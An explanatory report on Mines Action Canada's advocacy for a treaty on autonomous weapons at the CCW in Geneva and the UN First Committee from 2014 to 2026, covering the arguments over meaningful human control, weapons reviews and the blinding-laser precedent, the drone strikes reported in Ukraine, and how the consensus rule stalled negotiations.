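# Mines Action Canada's advocacy on autonomous weapons at the CCW and the UN General Assembly

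## Mines Action Canada and the two UN forums

Mines Action Canada is a disarmament organisation in Ottawa and a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Since 2014 the organisation has pressed for such a treaty in two forums. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. The other is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York, where states deal with disarmament and international security and decide by majority vote. NGOs can speak in both forums but cannot vote.

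The organisation's first cause was landmines. In its opening statement at the CCW in April 2015, reprinted in *2016* (Mines Action Canada, 2016), it said it had worked on indiscriminate weapons for more than twenty years, which means since the mid-1990s at the latest. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines. The organisation's next cause was cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. States negotiated a ban on those in 2008. It took effect on 1 August 2010, and 120 states had joined by March 2019, by Mines Action Canada's (2019) count. Both bans came after the weapons had injured people, but Mines Action Canada (2016) began its statement to that year's Geneva meeting by saying there was still time to act on autonomous weapons before a catastrophe. Campaigners call a prohibition agreed before a weapon is in use a pre-emptive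 ban.

The coalition launched in April 2013. A year later it had 51 member organisations and a steering committee of nine. *Time for international action on killer robots* (Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014) lists the committee's members. Five were international bodies, including Human Rights Watch, and four were national groups that worked internationally: Article 36 from Britain, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, PAX from the Netherlands, and Mines Action Canada. Mines Action Canada therefore had a say in the coalition's strategy from early on. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has since grown to more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

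Paul Hannon and Erin Hunt have been the organisation's main speakers. Hannon led it for 25 years and was executive director throughout the 2010s. Hunt started there as a youth volunteer in 2003 and was programme coordinator by 2016. In January 2023 the board made Hunt co-director with Hannon, and Mines Action Canada (2023) announced that Hannon would retire that July and Hunt would then become executive director. Hunt did take up the post, according to Mines Action Canada's account of a Geneva meeting in September 2025 and the biography in Forum on the Arms Trade's *Erin Hunt*.

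### Three terms

CCW documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners long preferred "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". All three terms refer to roughly the same weapons, but their exact definition has been disputed from the start. At the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, most delegations thought it too early to agree on one. In *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, Hunt (2016) offered the coalition's working concept of weapons that would operate without meaningful human control and would select and engage targets on their own, with no human making the decision to kill in each attack.

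The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses a wider definition. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and says they are "already a reality". Hunt, in 2016, was talking about future weapons. The difference is partly due to ten years of technological change and partly to the definition. The ICRC's has no clause about control, so a weapon can meet it even if its users tightly control where and when it operates.

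Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must keep real control over each use of force. The NGO Article 36 proposed the idea, and by 2014 it was a central message of the whole coalition. Michael Binnington, a research associate at Mines Action Canada, explained it in a guest post on the organization's site by describing three positions. With a human "in the loop", a person decides to use force. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it, but the person may not have enough time to judge what the machine is reporting, which would weaken their control. With the human "out of the loop", nobody controls the use of force, and the coalition set out to ban this last kind.

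Most of the states that spoke in May 2014 endorsed the idea in some form. The United States preferred "appropriate" levels of human judgment across the development and use of a weapon, a wording that allows the judgment to be exercised long before any attack. Human Rights Watch (2018) wanted humans to control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, partly because it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for a machine's unforeseeable actions. A draft that states were working on in November 2024 used the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which combines terms from both positions.

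An Article 36 review is a state's own legal check of whether a new weapon complies with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians. The name comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls such reviews a legal obligation "for many states"; not every state has joined the Protocol. The duty is also limited to armed conflict, so, as Mines Action Canada pointed out in December 2016, a review need not cover weapons for policing, border control or crowd control.

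### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980 with 128 member states, or "high contracting parties". Its main text sets out general terms, and separate protocols each restrict or ban a kind of weapon. Protocol IV, from 1995, banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol.

In November 2013, the annual meeting of CCW member states agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May, and two more followed in 2015 and 2016. These informal meetings make no decisions. Outside specialists give presentations, states and observers respond, and the chair writes a report for which the chair alone is responsible. In *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the coalition's coordinator, writes that the French chair's 2014 report went through with minimal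 edits and no debate because no government had to endorse it (Wareham, 2014).

That changed in December 2016, when the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Review Conferences take place about every five years, and states can use them to set new mandates. The group is open to every member state, states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It first met on 13–17 November 2017 and has met every year since. Unlike the reports of the informal meetings, its reports need the agreement of the states in the room, and they can only make recommendations. Only the annual meeting of member states or a Review Conference can open treaty negotiations.

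According to United Nations (2025), the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" that every state could accept, but "without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states draft the contents of a possible agreement while leaving open whether it would be a legally binding treaty or protocol, or only a political declaration. They worked on a "rolling text" that the chair revised between sessions, and the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations (2026). That November, the Seventh Review Conference extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

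Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member state objects. One government can therefore block a mandate, a report or the start of negotiations, no matter how many others support it.

### How the First Committee works

Every UN member state has a seat in the First Committee, which meets each autumn. States propose draft resolutions and adopt them by majority vote, so an objector can vote against a text and explain its reasons publicly but cannot block it alone. The majorities on autonomous weapons have been large, with 156 states backing a resolution in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). This procedure is easier, but the resolutions it produces are not binding. They can call for negotiations or set up consultations, and the votes can show how isolated the objectors are.

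### What an NGO can do without a vote

At the May 2014 meeting the coalition had its own nameplate and a seat in the room. According to Wareham, its members made statements in plenary, questioned the experts, handed out papers and met diplomats between sessions. They also ran four side events, each drawing more than 100 delegates. Mines Action Canada was still distributing papers in November 2017, when Hunt told the first session of the expert group that copies of an open letter from over 200 Canadian artificial intelligence experts were at the back of the room (Mines Action Canada, 2017).

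NGOs speak late in the order and have limited access. Hunt comes after more than fifty states and the ICRC in *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016), a speakers list compiled by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair of the expert group consulted observers online in January 2026. During the March session, however, states held informal consultations without civil society, according to WILPF (2026). Years earlier, in a statement given by video link from Ottawa and posted by Mines Action Canada as *CCW from a Distance*, Hannon had asked states to safeguard the role of NGOs in any new strand of the work.

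The coalition makes joint statements in the First Committee, and different people deliver them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2018) was its sixth there, which works out at one a year since 2013. Wareham spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control spoke in 2018, and Marta Kosmyna, the coalition's Silicon Valley lead, spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019). Mines Action Canada (2016) confirms that Hunt delivered the statement on 12 October 2016. That speech presents the coalition's view throughout, so it is not evidence of a separate Canadian position.

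The distinction between speaking for itself and speaking for the coalition is less clear in Geneva, where Mines Action Canada usually speaks in its own name but as a loyal member of the coalition. Hannon began the April 2018 statement by endorsing what the coalition's coordinator had already said (Mines Action Canada, 2018).

Mines Action Canada, which has no vote in the forums, also lobbied the Canadian government, which does. In the autumn of 2016 it asked supporters to write to their members of parliament and request a national policy on autonomous weapons, which Canada did not yet have. By the time of the video statement, Hannon could quote a mandate letter instructing Canada's foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban these weapons. It is hard to say whether the lobbying had much to do with that, since Canadian researchers had pushed in the same direction with their open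 letter.

### The interventions

Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the coalition, does not seem to have spoken at the first Geneva meeting. Wareham names eight member organisations that made statements in May 2014: Amnesty International, Article 36, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Nobel Women's Initiative, PAX and WILPF. Wareham also spoke for the coalition, which brings the total to nine, the same number of NGOs that she gives for the opening exchange in her report. Mines Action Canada contributed a handout on the blinding-laser protocol and some pens. At the time, it announced the handout as a memorandum on the lessons of Protocol IV and did not mention a speech.

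Its known plenary statements begin the following April.

| Date | Meeting | Speaker | Spoke for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2015 | CCW informal meeting, opening | Not named | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| April 2015 | CCW informal meeting, closing | Hannon | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| April 2016 | CCW informal meeting | Hannon | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| 12 October 2016 | First Committee | Hunt | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Hunt |
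| 12 December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Hunt | Itself | Reaching Critical Will |
| November 2017 | Expert group | Hunt | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| April 2018 | Expert group | Hannon | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| March 2019 | Expert group | Hannon | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| Undated, probably 2020 | Expert group, by video link | Hannon | Itself | Mines Action Canada |
| 14 December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference, general exchange | Not named | Itself | Speakers list |
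| 14 December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference, Main Committee I | Not named | Eight NGOs | Speakers list |
| September 2025 | Expert group | Hunt | Itself | Mines Action Canada |

The two entries for December 2021 come from Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, which lists the speakers in order but doesn't give their subjects. The eight NGOs' joint statement may well have been about one of the existing protocols rather than autonomous weapons, because the chair of the expert group spoke in Main Committee II, where the report on autonomous weapons had also gone in 2016.

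There is no known statement by Mines Action Canada in either forum for 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2026. This is weak evidence that it did not speak, since NGOs do not post everything they say. In September 2025, Hunt thanked the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, "as this is the first time" that the organisation was taking the floor. Hunt more likely meant the first time that week, since speakers in Geneva routinely thank the chair when they first speak in a given week. If Hunt meant the first time under this chair, the organisation had made no statement in the group's 2024 sessions or in March 2025.

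## The case for new law, and the view that existing law is enough

Both sides in Geneva accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. At the first meeting, in May 2014, the US delegation said it could not see how customary law would prohibit autonomy in weapons. It also asked on what basis a weapon with some lawful use could be called illegal in itself. Wareham reports that two of the invited lawyers largely agreed. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University called a ban unnecessary, and Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy thought existing law adequate and wanted guidance on weapons reviews instead. Russia's delegate added that humanitarian law matters even more when the weapon has autonomy. The United States and Russia still opposed binding rules on 16 November 2026, as did Israel, according to the Ukrainian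 news agency UNN's report *США і рф можуть заблокувати переговори про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026).

To make the case for new law, Mines Action Canada had to show that existing law leaves a gap and that a ban could fill it without unacceptable drawbacks. It made its arguments piecemeal between 2014 and about 2020, and some are much stronger than others.

### The blinding-laser precedent

Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memo for delegates to the first Geneva meeting, describes how CCW states came to agree on Protocol IV. Sweden raised the matter in the mid-1970s at ICRC meetings in Lucerne and Lugano, arguing that blinding soldiers caused unnecessary suffering. Delegates disagreed about whether anyone would ever build such weapons, and the idea got little support. Switzerland joined Sweden in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings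 between 1989 and 1991. In February 1993 France asked for a CCW Review Conference to work on landmines, and the supporters of a laser ban used the opportunity to bring up their own cause.

A few major military powers held out through the preparatory meetings. Some states feared that a ban would restrict other battlefield lasers, and the United States cited those that guide weapons. Sweden and others agreed to limit the ban to anti-personnel weapons, which allowed many of the big powers to accept it. The conference opened on 24 September 1995. Likely objectors stayed silent, and delegates agreed the text on 13 October. It took effect on 30 July 1998, after twenty ratifications.

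The organisation concluded that public revulsion can be reason enough for a ban, and that a narrow ban does not restrict the underlying technology, since armies still use lasers for many purposes. It credited Protocol IV with halting American and Chinese work on blinding lasers. It also advised delegates not to dwell on when autonomous weapons might arrive or how useful they might be, because states had set such questions aside in 1995. Hannon (2018) later pointed out that all five permanent members of the Security Council had joined the protocol.

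Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a longer memo on the same history, cites a 1994 Swedish working paper on blinding lasers. Sweden believed these weapons were already illegal, but argued that a general principle "does not suffice" when states need a definite answer about a new weapon. So a government can think that existing law covers a weapon and still want a treaty for certainty. This is a better answer to the American position than the claim that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

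But the analogy has a serious weakness. Blinding lasers were one narrow kind of weapon, which Protocol IV identifies by the injury they are designed to cause, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons. According to the AI Incident Database, a drone called the Bumblebee attacked a building held by Russian soldiers in 2025. It lost its link to the Ukrainian crew on the way down and finished the attack without them. Because the crew had chosen the building, the Bumblebee probably falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, but a software change alone might bring it within them.

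The 1995 agreement also required the United States to give up little. It gave up weapons designed to blind people and kept the lasers it wanted. It is hard to see how an agreement on autonomous weapons could require as little, because some navies already have anti-missile systems that work autonomously, as Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons* mentions. The Czech Republic came close to proposing such an agreement in 2014. Its delegate could accept a ban on search-and-destroy weapons with no human in the loop, but not on aircraft defence.

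Human Rights Watch concedes that the two weapons differ in many ways and argues that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons strengthens the case for a ban. It may well make a ban more necessary, but the precedent is supposed to show that a ban is feasible, and the differences between the weapons make it weaker evidence of that.

### Weapons reviews

Those who think existing law is enough often point to Article 36 reviews. In 2016 Mines Action Canada told delegates it wanted stricter, more open reviews, since few states had been willing to discuss theirs the year before. It then gave four reasons why better reviews would not be enough.

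One of Mines Action Canada's arguments was that the technology was moving too fast to wait for an international effort to improve weapons reviews. This argument was weak, because treaties also take time, and ten years later there is still no treaty.

Another doubt was that states designed weapons reviews for a different type of weapon. Autonomous weapons would blur the line between weapon and soldier, and they might be too complex to review. India had raised a similar doubt in 2014, noting that states drafted Article 36 when humans were central to the use of force. Israel's answer was to assess each system case by case. A user can limit a weapon to a certain territory, task or kind of target, and a programmer can make it wait for a human when the situation is unclear.

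That reply is reasonable for a tightly limited system, but less so for one that learns. Hunt (2017) asked how a reviewer would assess bias in the training data, and how a state would keep a system within the law if it kept learning after its review. A state could deal with continued learning by freezing the software and reviewing each update. Bias is harder to deal with because the reviewer would have to know how the training data differ from the people and vehicles the weapon will encounter, and in war nobody knows that reliably in advance.

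The organisation also objected that reviews are limited to armed conflict and so can miss police weapons. But the CCW has much the same limit, since its preamble, which Hunt quoted in 2017, refers to the law "applicable in armed conflict". A new CCW protocol could easily leave the same gap, so the objection is an argument for a broader treaty, perhaps one made outside the CCW.

Mines Action Canada thought the most important reason was moral. A review cannot settle whether it is acceptable for an algorithm to kill. The Netherlands partly answered this in 2014 by describing a review committee that weighs ethical and social considerations as well as legal ones, but such a committee can decide only for the Netherlands.

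Campaigners rely on the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The US delegation replied that the clause does not prohibit any weapon, and that if public opinion could decide what is lawful, the law would change whenever opinion did. The ICRC disagreed, recalling that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective way to deal with fast-changing technology. But even if the US is right, its objection only defeats the claim that the clause already bans autonomous weapons. States can still write a new ban for moral reasons, as they did for blinding laser weapons in 1995.

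### Cluster munitions

Mines Action Canada's best argument is probably the one it made in March 2019. Hannon (2019) recalled that a small number of CCW states had insisted for years that existing law covered cluster munitions. Many governments had presumably reviewed these weapons, found them lawful and bought them, and some had used them. A number of the same governments then joined a new treaty, negotiated outside the CCW, that banned them. Hannon asked how the general rules could be enough for an untested and unpredictable weapon if they were not enough for such a simple one.

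The word "presumably" is needed because states do not publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether they took place. Even so, the example shows a limit of every review. A reviewer can decide only whether a weapon complies with existing law, not whether that law protects civilians enough.

Defenders of existing law can reply that these governments changed their minds after years of civilian casualties, and that autonomous weapons had no such record in 2019. They can add that joining a treaty is a political choice, not necessarily an admission that the old law was deficient. The United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so it is poor evidence of what they might accept. Hannon partly answered this by saying that the treaty also affects countries outside it, where manufacturers and banks have dropped cluster munitions to protect their reputations.

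### Research and public trust

Some delegations worried that a ban would hold back useful robotics. In April 2016, Mines Action Canada answered by citing a robotics executive who had said at a workshop the week before that an autonomous system that can make a "kill or not kill" decision has no other application. A ban would therefore have no effect on research funding. Hunt added in 2017 that researchers were asking for a ban, including the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies. Their support is good evidence that people in the field did not expect a ban to ruin their work.

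The executive's remark applies almost only to the last step in an attack. A weapon that picks its own target has to navigate and recognise objects, and both abilities have civilian uses. The Swiss and Czech delegations had already warned in 2014 that the technology was closely linked to civilian research.

A case from 2026 shows how close military and civilian technology can be. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) described a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials said it carried terrain images to keep it on course, and code showing that its makers had trained it to recognise targets such as propane tanks. It ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia describes the minicomputer as a consumer product for students, developers and startups and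 does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. A gas company could use much the same software to inspect its tanks.

Mines Action Canada was right that a ban need not hurt research, because a rule about the kill decision covers so little of the technology. That narrow scope would also make the rule hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch would prohibit research only if the results could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons, or if the developers explicitly intended them for such weapons. This protects work on self-driving cars, but it also leaves a government free to develop most of what an autonomous weapon needs. Binnington, the research associate at Mines Action Canada, cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that export controls and verification can coexist with a healthy industry. Inspectors under that treaty can look for particular chemicals, whereas a line of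 code that removes the operator's approval is much easier to hide.

In a memo and a statement in April 2015, the organisation also responded to the worry about research by arguing that autonomous weapons themselves could erode public trust in robots generally and so limit the good that robotics could do. In the statement, it inferred this from the widespread opposition to the weapons in Canada, but people who dislike armed robots may still buy robot vacuum cleaners. The prediction was little more than a guess, as was the Canadian delegation's opposite suggestion in 2014 that the "ugh factor" might fade as civilian robots became common.

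### Whether definitions can wait

Hunt told the expert group in 2017 that it did not need specific definitions yet. Hannon said in 2019 that experience with cluster munitions had shown the importance of leaving definitions to the negotiations. In the later video statement, Hannon noted that Protocol IV defines permanent blindness but not laser weapons, and that this omission did not prevent the negotiations or an effective treaty.

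The comparison with blinding lasers is a bit too simple. Delegates in 1995 knew what a laser was, and the protocol's wording about weapons designed to blind largely defined what it covered. With autonomous weapons, the definition determines how much of an existing arsenal the treaty would cover. The US delegation saw "no clean dividing lines" between degrees of autonomy. In 2014 France thought it was too early to write a definition, but already wanted to exclude automated and remotely controlled systems. A government that relies on automatic missile defences will want to know before negotiations start whether it might have to give them up.

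A reluctant government can delay negotiations for years by demanding agreed definitions first. In 2014 the ICRC suggested avoiding this problem by focusing on a weapon's "critical functions", meaning how it selects and attacks targets, rather than trying to distinguish automated weapons from autonomous ones.

### Could machines spare civilians?

In May 2014, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a humanitarian case against a ban. He said that humans are "the weakest point in the kill chain" and that robots could be faster and smarter. He argued that, if properly developed and deployed, robots might behave more ethically than soldiers can and so save civilian lives. According to Wareham, whose coalition opposed this view, Arkin also opposed deploying such weapons unless they could comply with humanitarian law, and supported a moratorium while states agreed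 on definitions and found out whether the benefits were real.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. Sharkey said it takes an experienced commander to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Israel's delegation objected to any claim that machines could "never" reach a given level.

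Israel's view on this point has held up better. In 2015 Andrew Luth, a research associate at Mines Action Canada, wrote in a guest post that no program came close to humans at identifying objects even in still images, and that computer vision might need decades to catch up. According to Kramer, self-targeting drones now hunt for the categories of object they were trained to recognise more precisely than a human pilot can. But human rights groups still doubt that they can recognise a soldier who is injured or surrendering.

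Luth also argued that these weapons would need remote links anyway, so giving a human final approval would be simple. The war in Ukraine has made this argument less convincing, because drone pilots have become prime targets there and an autonomous drone needs no pilot. Some experts now go further than Arkin and think the law should require AI in weapons, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit.

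Arkin's argument depends on the weapons being "properly developed and deployed". Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia at recruitment centres and also at civilian objects such as petrol pumps. Better recognition does not protect civilian objects from an army that has chosen to attack them. Sharkey warned in 2014 that the weapons would spread widely, and the price of the Nvidia computer suggests that this was the more practical concern.

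### From a ban to a three-part treaty

Mines Action Canada's demand changed along the way. In April 2016 it wanted a new CCW protocol containing a pre-emptive ban. By March 2019 Hannon was talking about finding the "limits to autonomy", in a legally binding instrument negotiated "either here or elsewhere". The video statement, which probably dates from September 2020, set out what this instrument should contain:

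- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force
- prohibitions on those target-selecting weapons that are morally or legally unacceptable by nature
- positive obligations that help to keep every other weapon of this kind under meaningful human control

This is a better design than a simple ban because it treats autonomy as a function. A ship's missile defence could stay in service, subject to rules on how its crew controls it, while a weapon that hunts people might be prohibited. But the design is also more complex. States would have to agree which weapons are unacceptable by nature and how much control is enough for the rest, so they would still be arguing over definitions, though different ones.

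Hannon still used the older language in the same statement, asking whether future diplomats would have to write a treaty for the victims of autonomous weapons because this generation had missed its chance at a pre-emptive ban.

### The attacks reported in Ukraine

Two reports in 2026 suggest that the chance may already have passed. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) describes a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front and that after such a launch "we know everything will be dead". As a drone maker, he has an interest in impressing buyers, and Small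 Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

The evidence on the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July, which the New York Times published on 24 August, is more substantial. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists it. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras and minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Times reporters photographed the computers in two of the recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the investigators belong to one side in the war, and the photographed wreckage did not include the drone that killed the three civilians.

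Even if every detail is correct, the competing definitions may classify the strike differently. A person sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the drone then selected its target there. Under the ICRC's definition, that selection probably makes it an autonomous weapon. Under the working concept that Hunt presented in 2016, a lawyer could argue that a human had already decided on the attack. Defenders of existing law can also point out that if the petrol station was a civilian object, the attack was illegal whether a person or the drone did the aiming.

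On 25 August, the day after the Times report, the leaders of the UN and the Red Cross warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people on their own. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that neither organisation had confirmed any use of such machines on the battlefield. They called for a mixture of bans and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, which is close to what Hannon had proposed.

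Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was less guarded. In June he said of lethal autonomous weapons that "this reality is now upon us", according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* reported that in September he called for an urgent prohibition and voiced horror at the reports of the Russian drones, though Reuters had not verified those reports.

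If either account from Ukraine is right, a treaty can no longer be pre-emptive, though it could still come before mass use. According to Meduza, armies have so far used machine vision at scale only for the final approach, after an operator has chosen the target. But a ban on a weapon that has already killed people would be more like the cluster munitions treaty, which several of the largest military powers have never joined, than like Protocol IV.

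## The consensus rule and the stalled talks in Geneva

Mines Action Canada's first request to the CCW, in 2015 and 2016, was for a formal expert group to replace the informal meetings. On the opening day of the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, it warned that the chance to prevent harm would pass if states waited until everyone understood every aspect of the issue, and argued that they could keep learning inside a formal group. The conference set one up that week.

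The group lost a week of work when its August 2017 session was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues. The consensus rule did not cause this delay. When the group met in November, Hunt told delegates that "administrative challenges" did not make new law any less necessary, and asked for further talks in 2018. In April 2018, Hannon said 2017 was in many ways "a lost year" for efforts to prohibit the weapons at the CCW.

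In March 2019 the organisation asked for much more. Hannon urged member states to agree on a negotiating mandate that November and thought new law was possible by 2020, a very tight schedule even for governments that wanted a treaty. In November states endorsed eleven guiding principles instead, and the talks went on. Hannon had already begun to hint at leaving the CCW, saying that the treaty could come from there "or elsewhere" and that states dissatisfied with the CCW's work on cluster munitions had "found a new pathway".

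Hannon repeated the hint in the 2020 video statement and asked for a separate strand of work on moral and ethical concerns, including how anyone could test "the humanity of an algorithm". When the CCW expert group finished its report in September 2026, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported passages. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version does not mention ethical considerations or whether a weapon is predictable or explainable.

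In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that called the draft rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Hunt agreed that it was time to negotiate, but said that whether the path went through the CCW or another body "is for you the states to decide". Brazil submitted the statement to the annual meeting of member states that November. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*).

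### Opinion outside the room

The organisation often told delegates that people elsewhere were moving faster than they were. In November 2017 it cited the open letter in which Canadian AI experts told Prime Minister Justin Trudeau that weapons without meaningful human control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". In 2020 it cited the Canadian foreign minister's mandate letter, and Hannon complained that the CCW was not matching the letter's ambition.

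In 2025 Hunt quoted engineering students at the University of Ottawa. Mines Action Canada had been a "client" for their introductory design course, which meant it set a problem for them to solve. That year's teams converted commercial robots with pellet-firing turrets to peaceful uses and wrote manifestos from the robot's point of view. Hunt reported that the students unanimously opposed autonomous weapons and wanted clear legal guidelines for their careers. This is weak evidence of student opinion, because the organisation had chosen the problems to highlight the dangers of the weapons.

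The experts' letter is better evidence, though both examples have the same limitation as a way to put pressure on the CCW. Canadian opinion can change what Canada does, but under the consensus rule campaigners also have to win over every government that objects, and a letter to Trudeau was unlikely to change Russia's position.

The experts were still waiting for a reply from Ottawa five months later, according to Hannon. The mandate letter went further than anything Canada did in Geneva. In 2022 and 2023 Canada joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposals that started from existing humanitarian law, and it did not lead any push for a treaty. Nor did it join the sixteen countries that made a joint closing statement at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Reaching Critical Will lists Canada as speaking separately that day.

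### The Sixth Review Conference, 2021

Before that conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote that states could either agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol or take negotiations outside the CCW, but they did neither. On the last day of the expert group's meeting the week before, a few states had used the consensus rule to stop the group from recommending anything. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, says these states included the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Russia.

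At the conference, a majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, but the mandate they got was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which further discussion would satisfy. The consensus rule can even stop states from discussing a subject. Human Rights Watch reports that, at the same conference, Russia and Cuba blocked a widely supported Irish proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons.

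### The Seventh Review Conference, 2026

Support for a treaty was much greater five years later. By September 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 70 of the CCW's 128 member states in favour of negotiations. Halfway through the Seventh Review Conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

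The United States had submitted a paper on 4 November arguing for a non-binding text, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratifications. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year and thought states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating. A proposal in the conference papers allowed two years. The Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares these proposals with the decision.

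| Proposal | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| **Adopted decision** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

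Magnus Løvold, who writes the newsletter Spoiler Alert, followed the wording as it changed during the week. As Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tells it, the main steps were these:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol".
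3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
5. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
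6. By half past three both were gone, and the task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The majority made nearly all the concessions, probably because it had more to lose. The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the talks could not have continued if the conference had agreed on nothing. A government that did not want a treaty could accept that outcome. Russia's head of delegation also reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates could not check this, and they had little reason to argue with a delegation that said it had no authority to agree.

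Løvold favours a treaty, and the final bargaining took place behind closed doors, so some of the detail rests on what delegates said in the corridors. News reports also differ on who was to blame. An AFP story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026), says that Russia in particular slowed the talks, while CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. These accounts can both be true, because the other opponents did not need to reject the word "negotiate" if Russia was going to do so anyway.

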